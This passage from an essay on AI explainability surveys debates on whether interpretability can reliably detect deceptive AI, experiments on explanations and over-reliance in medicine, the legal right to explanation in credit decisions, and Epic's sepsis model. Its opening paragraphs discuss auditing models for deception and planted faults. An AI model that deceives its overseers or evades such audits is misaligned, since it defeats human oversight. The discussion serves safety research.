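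Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), written in a personal capacity. Nanda doubts that current research, in interpretability or anything else, will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, but still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several. Nanda also objects that people dismiss black-box methods as imperfect but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. The AuditBench results, published nine months later, support this objection, since the black-box tools did better there.

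One commenter on the post added that other people may not accept evidence of deception that comes only from a model's internals. A company deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model would probably want to see it misbehave. Testers might still use internal evidence to decide where to look for that behaviour.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further than Nanda. They argue that years of mechanistic work have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves because the work rests on a flawed assumption. They note that Google DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. Their criticism is fair if "insight" means a dependable safety check. It goes too far as a statement about the whole field, because researchers fully explained the small clock-arithmetic network and a sparse autoencoder helped to expose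 the bias against regulation.

Nanda has since moved closer to their position. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead". Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes, which are small classifiers that each detect one kind of information in a model's internal activity, are very simple but actually work. In December 2025, Nanda said the DeepMind team had given up trying to understand models completely and would judge its methods by whether they help with specific tasks that researchers can check.

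Accepting an interpretability tool because it has a record of being right means accepting it for the same reason that reliabilists accept a black-box model. So far that record comes largely from finding faults that researchers planted, and nobody knows how well it carries over to faults that arise in ordinary training.

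## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

Auditors can spend days examining a model, but a doctor may have only a few minutes to decide whether to follow its prediction for a patient. Many people hope an explanation will make her less likely to follow a wrong prediction, a mistake researchers call over-reliance, without making her reject correct ones. To test this, researchers compare the decisions of people who see only a prediction with those of people who also see an explanation.

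### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran such an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They did two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, and in three of those six the model was deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

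The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time when working alone. The table shows the change in their accuracy with the model, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about 4 points worse than with no AI.

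According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction. But she couldn't tell from the irrelevant features which disease the patient had, so she still had to make the diagnosis herself, after seeing a wrong answer.

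### A readable model of apartment prices

The trouble may be that a heat map only approximates what the model did, a problem that an inherently interpretable model doesn't have. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on such a model, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

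People who saw the formula that used two facts were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the black box that used eight facts, and on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better by copying their model's predictions.

The important test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box, even though they could have spotted the fault from the weights.

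Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people who were reading the weights from noticing the odd apartment. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and those given the readable model corrected its mistakes better than before. Both changes are easy to make, and neither requires a readable model.

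The participants were members of the public paid a couple of dollars, whereas a doctor who uses the same score every day would know its quirks. The result doesn't conflict with the pneumonia case, where a research team had time to go through its model with doctors before anyone used it. But it does suggest that people can miss a model's mistakes even when the model is readable.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

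A user's accuracy depends on two habits, and an explanation can improve one while damaging the other:

accuracy = q × agreement + (1 − q) × recovery

Here q is the share of the model's predictions that are right. Agreement is how often the user accepts a right prediction, and recovery is how often she replaces a wrong one with the right answer.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both habits in university students. One experiment used visual puzzles in which students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Another used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Each student got ten hard items, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Each group had 20 students.

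| Task and what students saw besides the prediction | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: explanation written by AI | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
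| Logic: explanation written by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, students shown probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 errors, while students shown fluent explanations recovered from only 13. This is at most weak evidence against explanations, because the differences in recovery across the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The groups also differed in more than the display, since the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, and the probabilities came from a network built for such puzzles.

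The result on the logic questions was the opposite, and much firmer. Students with AI-written explanations beat every other group and were the only ones to exceed the AI's score of 60%, though they still missed more than half of its errors.

The formula also shows why a hospital can't simply copy the display that did best in the experiment. If the puzzle model had been right 95% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored about 81% and the probability group about 74%, because the probability group rejected more good advice. The two groups would have scored the same if the model had been right about 72% of the time. Experiments like these include many wrong predictions in order to study errors, so they are a poor guide to the best display for a very accurate model.

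### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The most plausible way to reconcile these results is that an explanation helps if checking the answer with it takes less work than finding the answer unaided. Suppose a model is wrong in 1 case out of 20, and working out each case unaided takes ten minutes. A doctor who rechecks every case spends 200 minutes for each error she finds, and few doctors could keep that up. If an explanation lets her check a case in one minute, the time per error falls to 20 minutes.

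An explanation of a logic question is in the same language as the question, so a reader can compare each step with the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn a verbal description back into shapes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason for their opposite results, although the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed.

Other experiments fit this account. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions with an AI's help switched answers appropriately 12% more often when the AI's explanations cited specific evidence in the question. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies. Explanations helped people detect deceptive writing but did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, apparently because the explanations contained hardly anything people couldn't already see.

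Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, gave factory workers and radiologists a model's score, either alone or with a heat map. The radiologists were looking for lesions in chest X-rays, and those with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. The experts with heat maps were also more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. A radiologist can look at a highlighted spot and judge whether it is a lesion, much as radiologists in MASAI could judge the areas that Transpara marked. In Jabbour's cases, a highlighted patch of lung was probably less useful, because it couldn't show which of three diseases had caused the patient's breathing trouble.

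An explanation that people can't check may make them more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues also had 27 students answer visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer, after seeing it, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the students saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a larger study of 301 people by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations raised confidence in an AI's answers but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

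### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Language models can now write an argument for a diagnosis, which should be easier to check than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without GPT-4. The others saw its diagnosis by itself, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

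Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw a model's reasoning along with its diagnosis were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. This is one of the best results for explanations among medical experts. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

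Their figures give that conclusion only limited support. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so some of the benefit probably came from better advice. The advantage persisted when the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasoning also doesn't seem to have made radiologists much better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, they adopted its diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw its reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time if they saw the diagnosis with only a few accompanying words, depending on whether those words were correct.

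Radiologists did worse with the list of five possible diagnoses, adopting its first suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong. The format had looked like good practice because doctors learn to compare several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The wrong cases weren't the same in every group, which may account for part of the gap.

### What the reviews find

Because the results are so mixed, averages over many experiments are useful, though they have their own problems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In October 2026 they published a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, which uses AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers, and covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard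 deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone.

The newer analysis also found that AI raised people's performance more when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. The comparison also covers only overall performance, which explanations could improve by leading people to accept more good advice, without making them better at catching errors.

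*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalysed the 74 studies in the 2024 review, suggests that explanations often disappoint because people don't find out whether each answer was right. Human–AI teams tended to outperform the better of the human and the AI alone when participants got both explanations and this feedback, but to do worse when they got explanations without it. People may need to see outcomes to learn which explanations point to a wrong answer. But the study's 2025 preprint counts only ten studies that gave feedback, so this needs a direct test. Feedback would also be hard to give promptly in breast screening, where a radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer.

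Reviews limited to medicine are no more conclusive. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led them to accept more wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only 8 of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

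### Confidence figures

Doctors can use a confidence figure, such as "82% likely to be pneumonia", to decide which predictions to check again, even though it gives no reasons for the prediction. Testers can check the figure without examining how the model works, by seeing whether about 82% of the predictions with that figure turn out to be right. A model that passes this test at every confidence level is well calibrated.

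*AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier medical research in which AI advice with confidence scores improved diagnosis more than advice without them, but it also warns that modern neural networks are often badly calibrated. On the logic questions, for example, GPT-5 frequently gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw those probabilities did no better than students who saw only the prediction.

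Software can also use the figure directly. Cohen, Feng and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the second, and had otherwise kept the student's. They worked this out afterwards from the same students' answers, so the improvement may not hold up with new students.

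Confidence figures are most likely to be unreliable when a doctor most needs them. A model that relies on a shortcut can give high confidence to a wrong answer, and a model that was well calibrated at one hospital may not be at the next. Two of the kidney models, for example, gave wrong predictions with high confidence for most of the new patients. An explanation could in principle expose such an error, but only if the doctor recognises it in the explanation.

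### False understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators shouldn't require post-hoc explanations of medical models. These explanations only approximate the black box, so a doctor who reads one gets what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works.

They also raise practical objections. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. After an accident, a plausible but wrong explanation could mislead investigators. People also tend to turn explanations into stories that fit what they already believe. A rule requiring explanations would push developers towards models that are easy to approximate, which may be less accurate on images or genetic data.

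Like London, Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely on clinical trials instead for at least some of the riskier devices. They don't object to inherently interpretable models, and would prefer them for some decisions, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to such critics in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, published in the *Hastings Center Report*. They accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues' explanations, which are often post-hoc too. An approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's data were different. It can also help her justify her decision, particularly if she knows how reliable the system is and how its makers built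 it.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring rely mainly on Senoner's experiment with radiologists for evidence that explanations improve accuracy. The experiment refutes the claim that post-hoc explanations never help, but it doesn't show that such explanations usually help. They say more research should establish when explanations do. Their point about predicting the model's output is weaker than it sounds, because the people who could best predict the apartment formula's output were no better at catching its worst mistake.

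They also propose ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making doctors record their own judgement first or wait 30 seconds before seeing the AI's advice. The apartment experiments give some support to the first idea. The drawback of the second is that a radiologist who reads 100 scans in a day would spend 50 minutes waiting.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Babic and colleagues oppose requiring explanations, while Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend their use. A regulator could agree with both by letting manufacturers include an explanation if a trial shows that it helps, without requiring one.

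### What this does to the case for substitution

Heat maps often don't help doctors catch a model's errors, so a defender of the substitution claim can fairly reject catching errors as a reason for regulators to require explanations, at least where nobody has tested the explanation on the people who will use it. This doesn't affect the case for inspection by developers, since a heat map that a busy clinician ignores may still help an engineer find a shortcut the model has learned.

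But even when explanations fail, a model's performance isn't necessarily sufficient. In Jabbour's study, clinicians were right 73% of the time alone and about 62% of the time with the biased model, so doctors are a weak safeguard, with or without a heat map. A hospital might accept a model with known faults because a doctor always makes the final decision, but it needs stronger evidence about the model the less it can rely on doctors to catch errors.

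The model's accuracy isn't enough evidence of how well people will perform with it, either. With an AI that was right on 60% of the logic questions, students scored from 47.0% to 72.5%, depending on what else was on the screen. The important measure is how well doctors perform with the display they will actually have, and a trial like MASAI provides it. Even a trial can provide little evidence about how doctors handle errors if the model rarely makes any. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors in 1,000 cases, so researchers who want to compare displays may have to add known failures deliberately, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

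## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

A trial like MASAI can show that a screening service works at least as well with a model as without it, and many patients may want little more than that. But people who are refused a loan or denied parole usually want to know why, and whether they can do anything about it.

### What a track record leaves open

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, of whom 950 would have defaulted and 50 would have repaid. Its model is correct in 95% of these refusals, which may be a good reason to use it. But the figure is the same for all 1,000 people, so none of them can use it to find out whether they are among the 50.

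The lender may not know the figure either, because it normally has no repayment data on the people it refused. A challenge from a refused applicant is one of the few ways it can discover this kind of mistake. Stewart (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Explanation* that giving people evidence about decisions reveals faults that organisations would otherwise miss.

A loan applicant may suspect that the lender has a wrong figure on file. She may accept the decision but want to know what to change before she applies again, which researchers call recourse. Or she may think the decision or the rule behind it is wrong and want to contest it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse and contesting from the question of whether anyone should use the model at all. A track record helps answer that question, and developers and institutions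 are responsible for supplying one. But an applicant who challenges a single decision has to find the error herself, usually with far less information than the lender has.

### The right to explanation and the double standard

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation in a 2022 paper of that name. People subject to the rules of employers, courts and welfare offices have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know how the rules work to plan their lives and to object when a rule is unfair or someone applies it wrongly.

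Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after he took a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, but reports from earlier jobs indicated that it hadn't affected his work. He couldn't argue that the test was irrelevant until he knew that it had counted against him.

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands of this kind hold software to a double standard, because human decision-makers are opaque too. Nobody can trace how a judge's brain arrives at a sentence, but people accept an explanation that gives the judge's reasons.

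This is a good reply to anyone who wants a mechanistic explanation of every refusal, but a much weaker one to Vredenburgh, because people do expect reasons from human officials. American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, when loan officers made many of the decisions. A loan officer's stated reason may not be her real one, but if she says an applicant's debts are too high, the applicant can check the debts. Stewart adds that lawyers can question a human decision-maker under oath, whereas people can examine an algorithm only if they have access to test it.

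Another reply is that an institution can justify its procedure without explaining the model. In a 2022 paper on medical AI, Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning proposed "institutional explanations", which cover how an institution tested a system, what it assumed, and how it audits the results. Such an explanation gives much more than an accuracy figure and fits Alex John London's conditions for tested models. But Theunissen and Browning intended it for medical professionals, who need to know when to rely on a system. A patient and her hospital also mostly want the same thing, a correct diagnosis. A refused applicant and a lender are opponents, as Huang and Grote point out, and the lender may prefer that she never finds its mistake. An account of the lender's careful testing gives her a reason to think the procedure is sound, but it doesn't help her challenge the decision if the procedure failed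 in her case.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it.

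The firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. It had already told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic facts about her equally. It had also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

CK won in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the firm had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's answer included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate. The Vienna court asked the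 Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR creates a right to explanation. Scholars had argued for years over whether it does, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The GDPR entitles people to contest automated decisions, and they can't do so effectively if they don't understand the reasons for them. A firm therefore has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data clearly enough for that person to understand which data it used, even if the calculation is complicated.

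The judges ruled that merely handing over an algorithm or other complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step in detail, because neither explanation is concise or intelligible. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the data about CK had been different.

Some post-hoc explanations may not satisfy the word "actually". LIME, for example, produces a simple formula that is not the procedure the firm applied. A statement of what would have changed the result is safer, because the firm can get it by running the real model on altered data.

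A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's in that case and decides how much the person sees. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when access would compromise a trade secret, but the judges held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule.

The judgment clearly favors CK, but it doesn't adopt the expert's list. She can check her own data under a separate right of access, and the firm has to explain why the actual result differed from the one it sent her. Someone who receives a clear but false explanation could still have trouble telling that it is false. The Vienna court had worried about this, since a right to information is of little use if the firm can supply wrong information.

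### Credit-refusal notices in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons. The duty is still law. Stewart listed the Act among existing protections in March 2026. Because the duty is in the statute, a regulator can't abolish it by withdrawing guidance.

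A lender still has to decide which reasons to list. One method the official commentary on Regulation B allows is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for each $1,000 of income, subtracts 3 for each $1,000 of debt, adds 2 for each year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 56 points. An applicant earns $30,000, owes $6,000 and has been in her job for four years.

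| | Her points | Average for people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 62 |
| Debt | −18 | −12 |
| Years in job | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 56 |

She falls furthest behind on debt, so the notice would give debt as the main reason. The lender wouldn't have to say how much debt is too much, because the commentary doesn't require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. The notice helps her check for a mistake about her debts, but it is a poor guide to what she should change.

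### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask whoever used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (Article 86, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

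The GDPR right discussed in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output, such as when a loan officer follows a score. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and an explanation of the system's "role" could be much less detailed than the one CK won.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amending law (Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the main high-risk rules for these uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so on its face it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. A lender could therefore argue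 that it owes nothing under Article 86 until December 2027. Even then, it might owe nothing for a system already in use, because the amended Act exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly.

Borrowers also have a newer right under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose provisions apply from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of it and for a person to review the decision (SmarterArticles, 2026, *The Hollow Explanation*).

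### How counterfactual explanations work

The statement that the Court of Justice suggested for CK is close to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. It describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Software usually searches for the smallest such change:

x* = the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = "approve"

Here x is the applicant's data and f is the model. The applicant with 50 points needs 6 more, so the lender could truthfully give her any of these explanations:

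- Approved if income were $3,000 higher.
- Approved if debt were $2,000 lower.
- Approved after three more years in the same job.

A mixture such as $1,500 more income and $1,000 less debt would also work. The smallest change depends on how many dollars the software treats as equal to a year in a job, and no figure is obviously correct. But the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a black box, and people without training can understand the result.

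A counterfactual can still be bad advice. Suppose the applicant gets the extra $3,000 by moving to a better-paid job. Her income now earns 66 points, but her years in the job fall to zero, so her total drops to 48. She would have needed a raise of $7,000. This problem arises because the usual method treats each input as if it could change without affecting the others. Huang and Grote cite work by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who propose recommending actions instead, using a causal model to work out their side effects.

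### Which challenges a counterfactual supports

Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactuals can also help someone get a past decision reversed. They count information as useful for this if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

Counterfactual explanations are most promising for challenging discrimination. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to support a challenge. Behm would have needed more, because a counterfactual about his test score doesn't show that the score reflected his illness or that the illness was irrelevant to the job.

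A counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out discrimination. The employer could tell a rejected applicant that one more year of experience would have got him an interview, even if being white would have done so too. Discrimination mostly involves characteristics people can't change, such as race or age, so software that looks for useful advice will leave them out. Checking each characteristic separately can also miss discrimination. A model might accept a white man but reject a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman with the same record, so changing only the Black woman's race or only her sex would not change the result. With two such characteristics there are three combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

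Counterfactuals are less helpful to someone who argues that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. Learning that the prediction depended on his diet would give him a good argument that he is an exception to the pattern, but only if he knows enough about iron, fatigue and thalassemia to make it.

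Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find wrong data. Suppose the applicant with 50 points owes only $4,000, because the lender's file still lists a loan she has paid off. With the correct figure, she would have 56 points and get the loan. Only a counterfactual about debt would reveal the mistake, and the lender may instead tell her that she needed $3,000 more income. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether they are correct. This requires no explanation of the model, and it would also have been the obvious remedy for Glenn Rodriguez, whose parole score was miscalculated.

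### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more pessimistic about common explanation methods. They begin by defining what it means for a decision to be wrong. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x repays, and let τ be the lowest probability the lender will accept. Given those features, the lender should approve if

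p(x) > τ

What it really does is approve if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file. The decision can go wrong because the estimate is off or because the data are. Even a decision that is correct given the features can be wrong about the person, since some people with a low probability of repaying would have repaid.

An explanation can expose a fault in a model if it conflicts with common sense. Suppose a lender requires a 70% chance of repayment. Its model gives an applicant 62% for a $10,000 loan, and LIME indicates that asking for more would raise that figure. She tries $12,000 and gets 66%. If a larger loan can't make repayment more likely, at least one figure is wrong. But the error could be in the 66%, in which case the lender was right to refuse the $10,000 loan. Even if the 62% is wrong, the true figure might be 65%, which is still too low.

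Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same result for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for features sufficient to determine the output. Even when combined with sound common sense, these methods show only that the model makes a mistake about someone like the applicant. That may be enough to trigger a review, but not to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote ask only for a review, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

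According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three other kinds of evidence would give a person grounds to contest a decision. One is wrong data that would change the decision once corrected. Another is a fact the model didn't consider that overrides its prediction, such as Yaojun's thalassemia. The third is disagreement among equally well-supported models, which is common. D'Amour and colleagues found it among copies of a model that differed only in their random seed. If an equally well-supported model would have approved a loan applicant, the lender has no good reason to prefer the one that refused her.

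The third kind is the most doubtful. Equally good models will probably disagree about many applicants near the threshold. A lender that reversed every such refusal would take more risk than it had decided to accept, because the applicants it approved by luck wouldn't appeal. It could instead average the models' estimates, which would make each decision less arbitrary without favouring the people who appeal. The applicant also can't find this evidence alone, because she would need the lender's data to train other models.

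The framework holds lenders to their own standards, so it doesn't cover someone who objects to the standard itself. An applicant may think lenders shouldn't consider her neighbourhood at all, even if the model calculates correctly. She needs to know that the rule exists, and then a regulator, a court or public pressure to change it. An accurate model may make her position harder, because the lender can reply that neighbourhood does predict default.

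### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of questions themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the field. Behm could have asked whether a better test score would have changed the result, and the employer could not have given only the answers that suited it. Stewart calls a similar proposal "counterfactual interrogation rights" and wants people to have these rights before they have to file a lawsuit.

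Stewart also collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Among those that courts or regulators had resolved, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while people without any succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach a resolution. The coding may also widen the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which some may have been able to do because their case was already strong. People with full access can still lose, as they did in all six cases against online platforms, because American law shields platforms from liability.

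The proposal has drawbacks. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions because asking enough of them could let someone reconstruct a secret model or infer other people's data. Case workers are expensive. People who understand a model can also game it, and those who are already well off may be best placed to do so.

A lender can give a refused applicant most of what she needs while using a black-box model. She needs to see her data, test changes to it, and reach someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Robust predictive performance can't replace any of these, but she doesn't need a mechanistic account of the model either. A readable model would make the process easier. With the three-line points system, she could work out how any change to her data would affect the decision and notice the wrong debt figure without a case worker.

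## What institutions weigh when they deploy these models

A lender has to decide whether to use a model before it can owe anyone an explanation of the model's decisions. Hospitals, banks and aviation authorities face similar choices, often with a supplier's accuracy figures and little evidence of their own.

### The Epic sepsis model

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's patient-record software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

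Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%). About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of those patients promptly. Only 183 flagged patients, one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

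Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and dated onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics, which were also among the model's inputs. A model like this can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, much as the collapsed-lung model detected chest tubes. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

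Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, a type of model people can often interpret, but it was a black box because Epic kept it secret. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs might well have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or reacting to treatment that doctors had already started. But she couldn't have worked out from the list that the AUC would fall to 0.63; finding that out required testing the model.

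### What a local test would have cost

Epic knew how it had defined sepsis. A hospital using the model also had the data to discover the problem, because its records contained both the model's scores and the patients' later diagnoses.

About 1,500 stays would have been enough for the test, which used 38,455. With about 100 septic patients and 1,400 others, chance would rarely move a measured AUC by more than about 0.06, so the test could still tell 0.63 from 0.76. Michigan Medicine had that many stays in about two weeks. Staff time is the greater burden, since somebody has to define sepsis in terms a computer can search for, write the searches and check the results against patients' charts. When Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, later tested the second version of Epic's model, its researchers checked 35 charts by hand for this purpose.

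A small rural hospital is in a much worse position. If it sees five septic patients a month, it needs 20 months to collect 100 cases, and it may have nobody to analyse them.

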